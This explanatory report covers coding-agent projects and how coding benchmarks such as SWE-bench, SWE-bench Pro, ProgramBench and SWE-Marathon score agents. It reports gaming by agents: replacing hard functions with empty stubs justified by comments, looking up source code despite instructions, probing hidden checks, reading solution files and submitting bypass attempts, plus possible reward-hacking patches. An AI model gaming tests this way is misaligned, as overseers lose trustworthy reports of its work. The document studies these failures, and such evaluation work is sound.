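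Sumner kept changing the harness as problems appeared. At first, the agents ran git commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work, so he banned those commands. When he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify the change. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

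The translation passed the full test suite, but Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, the original Zig code updated a list inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from release versions, so the translated code skipped the update, and a feature for web developers broke in certain cases. Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun in June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by examining the program installed on his computer. Use in a working product is better evidence of usefulness than a demonstration. However, Sumner's claim that three engineers would have needed about a year is his own estimate.

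### When parallel agents help

The compiler and Bun had many faults that agents could fix separately, but not every project can be divided this way. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to write a program that predicts patterns in the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Each stage of the calculation feeds the next, so a small early error can distort everything after it. One agent therefore did most of the work in sequence, comparing its results with those of CLASS, an established program for the same calculation. After a few days and several restarts, the two programs' results agreed to within 1%.

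*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports a controlled test of parallel work by sub-agents, which are helpers with their own context windows. Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code can each start sub-agents during a task. The researchers ran 354 tasks in each product, once with this feature on and once with it off, for 2,124 runs in total. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The table gives the number of tasks solved, first without and then with sub-agents.

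| Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: single bug reports (100) | 71 → 71 | 83 → 59 | 77 → 59 |
| RepoZero: translation into another language (150) | 60 → 61 | 64 → 40 | 56 → 58 |
| NL2Repo-Bench: projects from a description (26) | 9 → 15 | 15 → 17 | 15 → 12 |
| ProgramBench: rebuilding whole programs (50) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| LoopsBench: a series of dependent changes (28) | 6 → 7 | 2 → 6 | 7 → 7 |
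| All tasks (354) | 146 → 154 | 164 → 122 | 155 → 136 |
| Tokens used, relative to no sub-agents | 3.3 times | 1.4 times | 2.4 times |

Claude Code and Kimi Code solved fewer tasks overall with sub-agents, and their losses are too large to attribute to chance. Codex solved eight more, but that gain could be due to chance. Sub-agents did best on LoopsBench, which required the most code and where the average share of tests passed rose by 3 to 6 percentage points for all three products. These gains are uncertain because there were only 28 tasks and one run per setting. Despite the parallel work, the average run took longer with sub-agents in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Even Codex, the only product to solve more tasks overall, used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with sub-agents and 7.7 million without.

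Li and colleagues found coordination failures in 650 of the 1,062 runs with the feature on. About a quarter of the failures involved agents changing the same or related files at the same time. Others came from poor time management. In one run, Kimi Code gave parts of a program for processing biological sequences to 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to return. It had allowed them two hours, but the whole task had a 40-minute limit. Only two reported back in time, the main agent never tested the combined program, and the result passed 92 of 440 tests. This kind of mistake would do less harm in a project with a limit of several days, so the losses in the table may not fully apply there.

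Sub-agents helped when they worked on clearly separate parts, tried competing solutions or checked the main agent's assumptions. In one ProgramBench task, Codex and a sub-agent each wrote a replacement for the same game program. Codex combined the best parts of both, and the result passed 292 of 391 tests. The version Codex wrote without sub-agents did not build. The researchers found these benefits by studying pairs of runs in which the one with sub-agents had done better or finished much sooner, so the examples do not show how often sub-agents help.

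### What the successful projects had in common

The compiler, the Bun port and the cosmology program had something outside the agents' control to check the work against. Carlini had established test suites and GCC, Sumner had Bun's tests and its original code, and the cosmology project had CLASS. Agents could see from these checks what was wrong, so each new session had something specific to do. Cursor's agents had web standards to implement, but they could commit code that did not compile. A new product often has no test suite or older version to compare with. For Anthropic's game maker, agents had to write the criteria themselves, and the engineer still judged the result by playing with it.

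People also kept improving the instructions and tests throughout these projects. A team that started with the finished harness but made no such improvements might get a different result. The successes also don't prove that a good test suite is enough, since projects that had one and failed may never have been published.

Outsiders cannot calculate a success rate from these projects, because companies that sell models or coding tools chose which ones to publish and outsiders do not know how many they abandoned. Carlini does report some failures by earlier Claude models on the same task. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. This shows progress between models, but not how often Opus 4.6 would succeed if he repeated the project. Li and colleagues did count every run on LoopsBench. Runs averaged between about 18 and 92 minutes,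 and no product solved more than 7 of the 28 tasks, with or without sub-agents.

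## How benchmarks decide whether a task has been solved

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, is the best-known benchmark for coding agents. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of it, and SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark with the same design. All three score a patch by running hidden tests, so errors in the tests make the scores less accurate.

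### How an old issue becomes a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. The researchers kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's test files. For each of the remaining 11,407 candidates, they ran the new tests twice, first without the rest of the pull request and then with it. They dropped any candidate that would not install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

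The agent gets the issue, which averages 195 words, and the old version of the project, which averages 438,000 lines of code. It does not see the original fix, known as the reference patch, which changes about 33 lines on average.

When the agent has finished, a scoring program restores the old version of the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. It then reads the log and calculates:

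task result = 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, otherwise 0

benchmark score = sum of task results ÷ number of tasks

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. An agent that fixes the bug but breaks one of those 51 scores zero, the same as an agent that submits nothing. The scoring program can also misread the log. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites the UTBoost project, whose corrections to the log reader alone changed the results of 79 patches on Verified.

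### One task, two wrong results

One task in Verified comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that the function misses the answer 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*, and gave the example `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. Both 17 × 17 and 0⁵ leave no remainder when divided by 17, so the function should return 0 as one of the answers.

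A correct patch that checks whether *p* divides *a* and, if so, includes 0 does everything the user asked for but fails the hidden tests. The original pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the task description contains only this one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

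If the hidden tests had checked only the user's example, a patch that returned 0 whenever *a* equals *p* × *p* would have passed. It would still have missed 0 when *a* is 34, which is also divisible by 17. An agent could write such a patch because it misunderstood the bug, or as a form of reward hacking.

Benchmark tests sometimes pass incorrect patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task about how the framework passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The new method accepts only text, so Django has to convert a password entered as a number. The official test tries only the password "secret", and 25 patches that left out the conversion passed it.

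### Why the rise from 2% to 96% is misleading

In October 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench. By the end of 2025, the top entry on the Verified leaderboard, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code in the TRAE harness, had reached 78.8%. In November 2026, *From Repositories to Training Environments* listed Claude Code as its harness and scores of 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.0% for Claude Opus 5.

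The first score and the later ones cover different tasks. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, then keeping 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. This removed many tasks that a competent programmer could have failed through no fault of their own.

Claude 2 was also not working as an agent, because it had to write its patch in a single reply, without running anything, from files that a search program chose. When the researchers gave it exactly the files that the original fix changed, its score rose to 4.8%. Part of the later improvement therefore comes from giving models tools and letting them work in a loop. Even scores for Verified alone can be hard to compare across dates. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a major upgrade to its harness in February 2026, and Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 tasks.

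SWE-bench Verified now does little to distinguish the top models. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.2 points apart on Verified, but 64.6% and 79.2%, respectively, on SWE-bench Pro. Some tests are also faulty, and models have seen some of the answers.

### OpenAI's audit of Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. Another team rechecked every problem that a reviewer had flagged.

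OpenAI judged that 82 of the 138 problems, or 59.4%, had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 49 of them, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one problem requires a change to a tool in Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't include that name, so a working solution with a differently named function fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tasks like this, but their filter missed it. In another 26 problems, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out, as in the SymPy task, and seven had other faults.

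The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, although The Decoder reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are a common reason for failing, so the rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower. For the whole benchmark, the audit gives a minimum of 82 out of 500 problems, or about 16%.

OpenAI also looked for contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's problems or answers during training. It became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django option called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model referred to Django having added this option around version 4.1.

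For a wider check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the answers, and a separate model judged whether it had revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini recited the description and the fix, including the line numbers. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI does not estimate how much this raised their scores. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had looked for a similar effect by comparing results on issues from before that year with results on newer ones. They found little difference for most models, but scores were below 5%, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

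Later scores make the audit's findings harder to interpret. A model that scores 96.2% on 500 tasks fails only 19, so it must pass at least 63 of the 82 that OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorized the original fixes, or it may be good at inferring unstated requirements from the surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too pessimistic about some tasks.

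### OpenAI's audit of Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Pro's tasks span four programming languages, and their fixes average 107 lines across four files. Its builders chose projects under strict open-source licences to reduce the risk of contamination, and clarified the task descriptions by adding requirements. In OpenAI's tests for contamination, no model could reproduce a complete fix from Pro word for word.

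The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of these tasks in July 2026. An automated filter first examined all 731 tasks, using the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 as possibly faulty. OpenAI then had two groups check the flagged tasks separately:

- AI agents based on Codex examined each task several times, with access to the project and its tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
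- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and gave their own judgment before looking at the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of Pro is broken lies between the two results. This is a share of the whole public benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for Verified. But no engineer reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

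The best model could score 80.3% with 30% of the tasks broken partly because "broken" includes tasks whose tests are too easy. The engineers named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. These tasks are too few to explain the score, so if the audit is right, the model must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro five months after making it.

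### Patches that pass although they are wrong

OpenAI's audit of SWE-benchVerified covered tasks that a model had often failed, so it was better suited to finding tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept incorrect ones. Other researchers started from patches that had passed.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed and ignores the rest of the project's tests. When they ran all of each project's tests on three agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, about 8% of the patches failed.

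A language model then wrote tests to distinguish each agent's patch from the reference patch. In one task, SymPy wrongly rejected an ordinary point as having imaginary coordinates if the user created it with a certain setting turned off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so SymPy also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. A new test that supplied an imaginary coordinate showed the difference. Overall, about 30% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference.

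A patch that differs may still be correct, since the issue may allow either behaviour. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, often because the issue did not specify what should happen.

Yu and colleagues built SWE-ABS, a system that strengthens the tests themselves. It uses GPT-5 to write tests for code that the original tests do not reach. It then generates deliberately faulty patches that still pass and writes further tests to catch them. Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on Verified at the end of 2025. The table compares this with other checks of passing patches.

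| Check | Patches checked | Patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's own tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| Tests written by the earlier UTBoost system | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) |
| Tests written by SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks whose new tests were at first too strict | 11,041 | 1,683 (15.2%) |

The rejection rate depends heavily on the check, so none of these figures is the true error rate. SWE-ABS may come closest because it searches most thoroughly for errors, but a model wrote its tests after seeing the reference patch, which can make them too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests that required details specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Of 100 rejected patches they classified by hand, 47 contained faulty logic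 and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual review of 251 patches that SWE-agent had produced with GPT-4. Of those patches, 12.75% were wrong but had passed the tests.

Under the SWE-ABS tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview moved up to first with 65.4%. These scores are far above the 2% scored in 2023, so weak tests exaggerate the progress but do not account for most of it. Stronger tests can still change which of two agents ranks higher when their published scores are a few points apart.

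Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, strengthened tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues chose the Pro tasks from those that at least one agent had passed.

### What maintainers would merge

A patch that behaves correctly may still be unsuitable for the project. In the METR study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches. The study used 95 Verified tasks from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. METR took the patches from Epoch AI's existing runs of GPT-5 and four Claude models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the hidden tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected.

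METR based its adjustment for disagreement among reviewers on 47 of the original human patches, of which the maintainers accepted 68%:

adjusted score = share of a model's patches accepted ÷ 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the scores from the hidden tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

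Maintainers accepted only a few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's failures were less serious because the maintainers objected only to the quality of the code. GPT-5 did considerably worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents because projects normally require tests. But the lack of the automatic checks that projects run on new code counted against the agents. The maintainers may also have recognised human patches that their project had already merged, which would raise the 68% and make the models' adjusted scores look worse. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap could reflect one person's standards.

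METR is confident about the size of the overall gap but unsure whether it is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference shrank to 4 points, with a large margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available when released. METR also thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, since an agent given a project's style rules might produce the same fix in a form the maintainer would accept.

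How solutions are judged also affects estimates of the 50% time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR got about 50 minutes using the hidden tests and 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short.

### Scoring the final state of a machine

In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at the command line of an isolated computer, and tests check the state of the machine after the agent has finished. For example, if the task is to set up a website with one password-protected page, the tests could request that page with and without the password. Any web server that responds correctly would pass.

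This avoids the fault in the Pylint task, because the tests don't need to call a function by name. They can still depend on something the instructions omit, such as the location of a file. They can also be too loose, for example if they pass the website even though it would not start again after a reboot. On version 2.1, *From Repositories to Training Environments* lists scores of 89.1% for Claude Opus 5, 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.7% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

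### What better scoring would cost

Fresh tasks reduce contamination. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-bench Goes Live, which collects recent issues so that researchers can test a model on problems newer than its training data. Someone has to keep finding issues and getting old versions of projects to run, and only one in five of the candidates that Jimenez and colleagues tried to run became a task. Each new set also differs in difficulty, so a lower score on it does not prove that a model had memorised the old one. The tests for new issues can also be just as weak as those for old ones.

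**Private tasks** stay out of public training data for longer. OpenAI now favours benchmarks written by experienced developers, which cost far more than collecting old pull requests. Outsiders cannot check private tasks, however. Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues were able to find faults in Verified because its tasks, tests and many of the submitted patches are public. A company that writes a private benchmark and sells a competing model also has an interest in the result. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a similar motive for abandoning Verified, since contamination can make rival models look better.

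Stronger tests are cheap to generate. SWE-ABS cost $4.98 for each task in which it exposed at least one wrong patch, compared with $80 for UTBoost. The $4.98 does not include the time people spent inspecting 500 tasks for tests that were too strict. SWE-ABS also needs a reference patch, so it cannot be used on problems no one has solved. Wu and colleagues recommend that anyone who adds tests report how many correct patches the tests reject as well as how many wrong ones they catch.

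**Review against a rubric**, a written list of criteria, can cover qualities that tests miss, such as whether the code is readable or duplicates an existing function. It requires skilled people to read every patch, and they often disagree. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches for correctness, with five judgments on each. The judgments were unanimous for only 118 patches. Using several reviewers per patch reveals these disagreements but multiplies the work, and a benchmark may need thousands of reviews each time someone releases a new set of models.

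## Benchmarks that ask for whole programs and long projects

The original fixes in SWE-bench average 33 lines of code, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent can write a whole program. Since late 2025, researchers have published benchmarks with much larger tasks, which fall into four kinds:

- The agent builds a repository from a written description, starting with an empty folder. Ding, Long and colleagues (2025), in *NL2Repo-Bench*, use Python libraries for this, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Repo*, use projects in six languages.
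- The agent reproduces the behaviour of existing software without seeing its source code. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, use complete programs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RepoZero*, use libraries, which the agent must rewrite in another programming language.
- The agent carries a project from one released version to the next. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoadmapBench*, take their tasks from real upgrades.
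- The agent has to finish a project chosen for its length. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, set tasks such as cloning a commercial product, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, mix software projects with games and scientific data analysis.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the score counts | Limit per run | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 Python libraries | Average share of tests passed | No limit on steps | 75.3%, Claude Opus 5 (November 2026) |
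| Zero2Repo | 17 open-source projects | Projects that pass every test | 2 hours | 88.2%, GPT-6 Astra in Codex (October 2026) |
| ProgramBench | 200 open-source programs | Programs that pass every test | 6 hours or 1,000 steps | 0%, all nine models (May 2026) |
| RepoZero | 400 Python-to-JavaScript and 200 C/C++-to-Rust tasks | Tasks where all outputs match exactly | No limit on steps | 51.5% and 44.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands (May 2026) |
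| RoadmapBench | 115 upgrades of 17 projects | Upgrades with every part complete | 2 hours | 39.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands (May 2026) |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 projects from 11 contributors | Runs that pass every check | 2 to 10 hours | Below 30% (June 2026) |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 adapted or newly written tasks | Tasks with at least 95% of the marks | 90 minutes | 28.3%, Grok 4.5 in Terminus 2 (October 2026) |

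These percentages do not rank the benchmarks by difficulty, because they are percentages of different things. Some are also based on very few tasks, so a single task is worth almost 6 percentage points on Zero2Repo and 5 on SWE-Marathon.

### What the agent has to work from

For NL2Repo-Bench, people wrote each description by studying a finished library. The descriptions average 18,800 tokens. They list the classes and functions the agent must provide, because the library's original tests call them by name. The agent decides how to organise the code but does not design the interface other programmers would use.

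Language models write the task descriptions and tests for Zero2Repo. Yang and colleagues release a task only if a version adapted from the original project passes the tests and deliberately faulty versions fail them. In one task, the agent writes a program that reads TOML, a format for settings files. The program must let users choose how it stores decimal numbers, and a hidden test selects exact decimals and checks that 0.1 comes back as exactly 0.1. The agent cannot reach code-hosting sites or install the original project. However, the first 11 tasks come from well-known projects that were probably in the models' training data, so the models may remember them and would probably score lower on unfamiliar projects.

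ProgramBench asks an agent to reproduce a program from its documentation and a working copy that the agent can run but not open. To reproduce jq, a tool for searching data files, the agent might run a search on a small file, note the output and write code that gives the same result. The hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, compare only outputs and other visible effects, so the agent can use any programming language and structure.

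Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to reproducing a program, passing at least 95% of the tests on six of the 200 programs (3%). The step limit was not the main obstacle, since Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls to the model and GPT-5.4 only 16. The main experiment kept the internet off, but Yang and colleagues also tried giving four models access while telling them not to cheat. A panel of nine model judges flagged cheating on between 20% and 36% of tasks for three of the four, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain.

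RepoZero's tasks are smaller. Each is based on a file of test code that makes 1 to 20 calls to a library. The agent receives a description of the functions and four examples, and may not use outside packages or call the original code. Switching from the open-source harness OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent raised the share of Python-to-JavaScript tasks that GLM-5 solved from 27.5% to 45.5%.

An agent working on RoadmapBench starts with an old version of a project and a list of new features to add, usually about five. Xu and colleagues removed the later versions from the project's history so that the agent could not copy them. The real upgrades changed a median of 3,700 lines in 51 files. The agent has to make its additions work with other people's code, unlike an agent that starts with an empty folder.

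SWE-Marathon's tasks include translating Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, from Go into Rust, and building a working copy of Slack. Around 3,600 tests check the Kubernetes translation. The Slack copy gets one score from tests of its messaging functions and another from a second agent that uses the program through its interface. The final score is the lower of the two, so a copy with an unusable interface fails even if all its other functions work.

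Desai and colleagues also used a model to check the records of 1,300 runs for reward hacking. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one suspicious action, such as probing the hidden checks or reading a solution file. In 10.2%, it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checks. None of these attempts to cheat earned credit, though the audit could have missed cheating that left no trace. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.5 submitting a bypass attempt in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

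### When 95 of 100 tests pass

Suppose the web version of the expenses program has 100 hidden tests: 30 for accounts, 40 for splitting bills, 25 for currencies and 5 for saving data. One agent's program fails five currency tests because it shows Japanese yen with two decimal places. Another agent's program fails all five saving tests because it loses every record when the server restarts. Both programs pass 95 tests, but the first is nearly finished and the second is unusable.

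Some benchmarks try to give a better picture by dividing the task into parts. RoadmapBench gives each part a weight and calculates:

task score = total weight of the parts that pass ÷ total weight of all parts

A part passes only if the agent gets all of it right. The table shows what the two expenses programs would score under different rules. In the last row, accounts have a weight of 2, splitting 3, currencies 3 and saving 1.

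| Scoring rule | Shows yen incorrectly | Loses all records |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 95% | 95% |
| All or nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Four parts with equal weights | 75% | 75% |
| Four parts weighted by difficulty | 67% | 89% |

RoadmapBench weights parts by how hard they are to implement, as in the last row. Saving data is the easiest part of this invented program, so the version that loses all its data gets the higher score. Weights based on importance to users would reverse the ranking, but someone would have to decide which parts matter most to them.

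All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit to a program that loses its data, but it also gives a nearly finished program the same score as an empty folder. In Zero2Repo, 172 of 306 runs failed. In 95 of those failed runs, the submitted program passed at least 90% of the hidden tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 failed one task despite passing 387 of 388 tests. Another 51 failed runs never got a complete test result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or did not submit anything. Yang and colleagues have not yet traced the failed tests to particular faults, so it is unclear how many of the 95 programs would have been usable.

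An all-or-nothing score also depends on the number of tests. If an agent had an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test, it would pass all 52 tests of a typical SWE-bench task with probability 0.999⁵² ≈ 95%, but all 770 tests, the median in ProgramBench, with probability 0.999⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 46%. This calculation exaggerates the effect because real failures are not independent, and one fault can break many tests. Still, agents that score 0% on ProgramBench could have produced programs that partly work.

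The choice of scoring can change which model comes first. When Ding and colleagues released NL2Repo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code had the highest average share of tests passed, at 40.2%, and completed 3 of the 104 libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 37.0% but completed 5. On RoadmapBench, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had almost the same partial score, 0.497 and 0.486, but GPT-5.4 completed 29.6% of the upgrades and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 18.3%.

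Li and colleagues argue that long tasks need partial scores. They tested 17 models on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, and only 50 of the 782 runs reached 95% of the marks. Another 491 made some progress, and 241 made almost none. If only full marks counted, ten of the models would tie at zero, and the benchmark could not show which of them was improving. This is a good reason to use partial scores for comparing or training models. The share of tasks completed is more useful to someone who needs finished software, but a small change in the threshold for completion can alter it. Grok 4.5 reached 95% of the marks on 13 tasks but full marks on only 9.

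### How quickly the scores age

NL2Repo-Bench scores are the average share of tests passed. The best score was 40.2% in December 2025. In November 2026, the comparison table in *From Repositories to Training Environments* listed 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the earlier statement that agents pass fewer than half of the tests was out of date within a year. The table does not include the number of complete libraries Claude Opus 5 built.

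The paper also does not say where the scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers came from. The researchers ran the model they had trained, but some cells for the other models are empty, which suggests that the researchers copied at least some published scores instead of running every model. If so, the 75.3% may be Anthropic's own figure, and scores in different rows may come from different harnesses or settings.

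Better programming may not explain all of the improvement. GPT-5 scored 21.7% in 2025, and in 84.5% of its runs it never declared the task finished. It often stopped to ask whether it should continue, with no user there to answer. A later model could gain many points just by continuing to work. Training on similar tasks also helps. The same paper's small model, which was trained to rebuild repositories, scored slightly above GPT-5.5's 45.1% on NL2Repo-Bench, but it scored 40.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.5.

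A low score at launch partly results from how researchers choose tasks. Xu and colleagues accepted a RoadmapBench task only when stronger and weaker models got different scores on it. Li and colleagues repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on their tasks and adjusted them until they were hard but still possible, then kept 46 of 120 candidates. Zero2Repo started with well-known projects, and GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of its 17 tasks (88.2%) in the month the benchmark appeared. The gap between that score and the 28.3% on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench therefore reflects the choice of tasks as well as the different models, scoring rules and time limits.

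Several of the other scores come from older models. The newest model in the RoadmapBench results is Claude Opus 4.7, and the newest in SWE-Marathon are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so neither benchmark's results cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The later ProgramBench experiment on sub-agents included Claude Opus 5, and again no agent solved a task, although the experiment used only 50 of the tasks and different harnesses.

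### What "long" means

Researchers call all these tasks long, but they measure length in different ways. One measure is the number of lines in the original software, with a median of 8,635 for ProgramBench and about 3,000 for NL2Repo-Bench. However, an agent may solve the same problem with much less code or much more. Line counts also don't reflect work that is mainly trial and error. One SWE-Marathon task is to rearrange the instructions of a small program so that it finishes in fewer than 1,250 processor cycles, which could take many attempts without adding much code.

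Token counts vary even more. Runs on SWE-Marathon averaged 27.2 million tokens, but the median was 7.6 million, because a few runs used far more, up to 877 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of all these tokens. Most of the rest were earlier material that the harness resent at each step, so the total depends heavily on the harness. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens in the Terminus 2 harness and 4.8 million in Codex.

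Papers also differ in which tokens they count. Xu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 used 44,000 tokens per RoadmapBench task, counting only the text that the model wrote. SWE-Marathon's figure of 27.2 million is about 600 times as large, but its average falls to roughly 140,000, about three times the RoadmapBench figure, if only the models' own text is counted.

Agents that use more tokens do not necessarily get more useful work done. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each SWE-Marathon task by tokens used, the 20% of runs that used the fewest succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the 20% that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. On Zero2Repo, GPT-6 Astra in Codex used 25 million tokens to attempt all 17 tasks and solved 15, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 232 million and solved 7. DeepSeek's tokens were so much cheaper, however, that its 17 attempts cost $3.36 in total,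 compared with $80.57 for Astra's.

Agent hours depend on the model's speed and on when the researchers stop the run. Runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench averaged 88.9 minutes with a 90-minute limit, and 79% of the unsuccessful runs ended because time ran out. The average therefore reflects the limit more than how long the tasks would take to finish. In Zero2Repo, Astra averaged only 15 minutes per project in Codex, although the limit was two hours.

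Human working time is the closest measure of a job's size for someone deciding whether to delegate it. SWE-Marathon's tasks would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, but these figures do not come from timing people doing the work. The agents' time limits of 2 to 10 hours cannot be converted into human hours, because most runs failed. Line counts cannot replace human timings either, since a difficult algorithm can take longer to write than a much larger set of routine functions. METR's task suite gives a human working time for each task, so success rates can be related to the length of the work.

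## The time horizon: converting success rates into lengths of human work

METR's time horizon converts an agent's results on a set of tasks into a single length of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it because ordinary benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty to compare very different models. GPT-2 would have scored zero on a test that suits current agents, and a test it could partly pass would be far too easy for them. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale.

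### From tasks to a horizon

METR first chooses the tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program must be able to score each one. A task also has to be a single piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

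| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a financial testing tool for graphics processors, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

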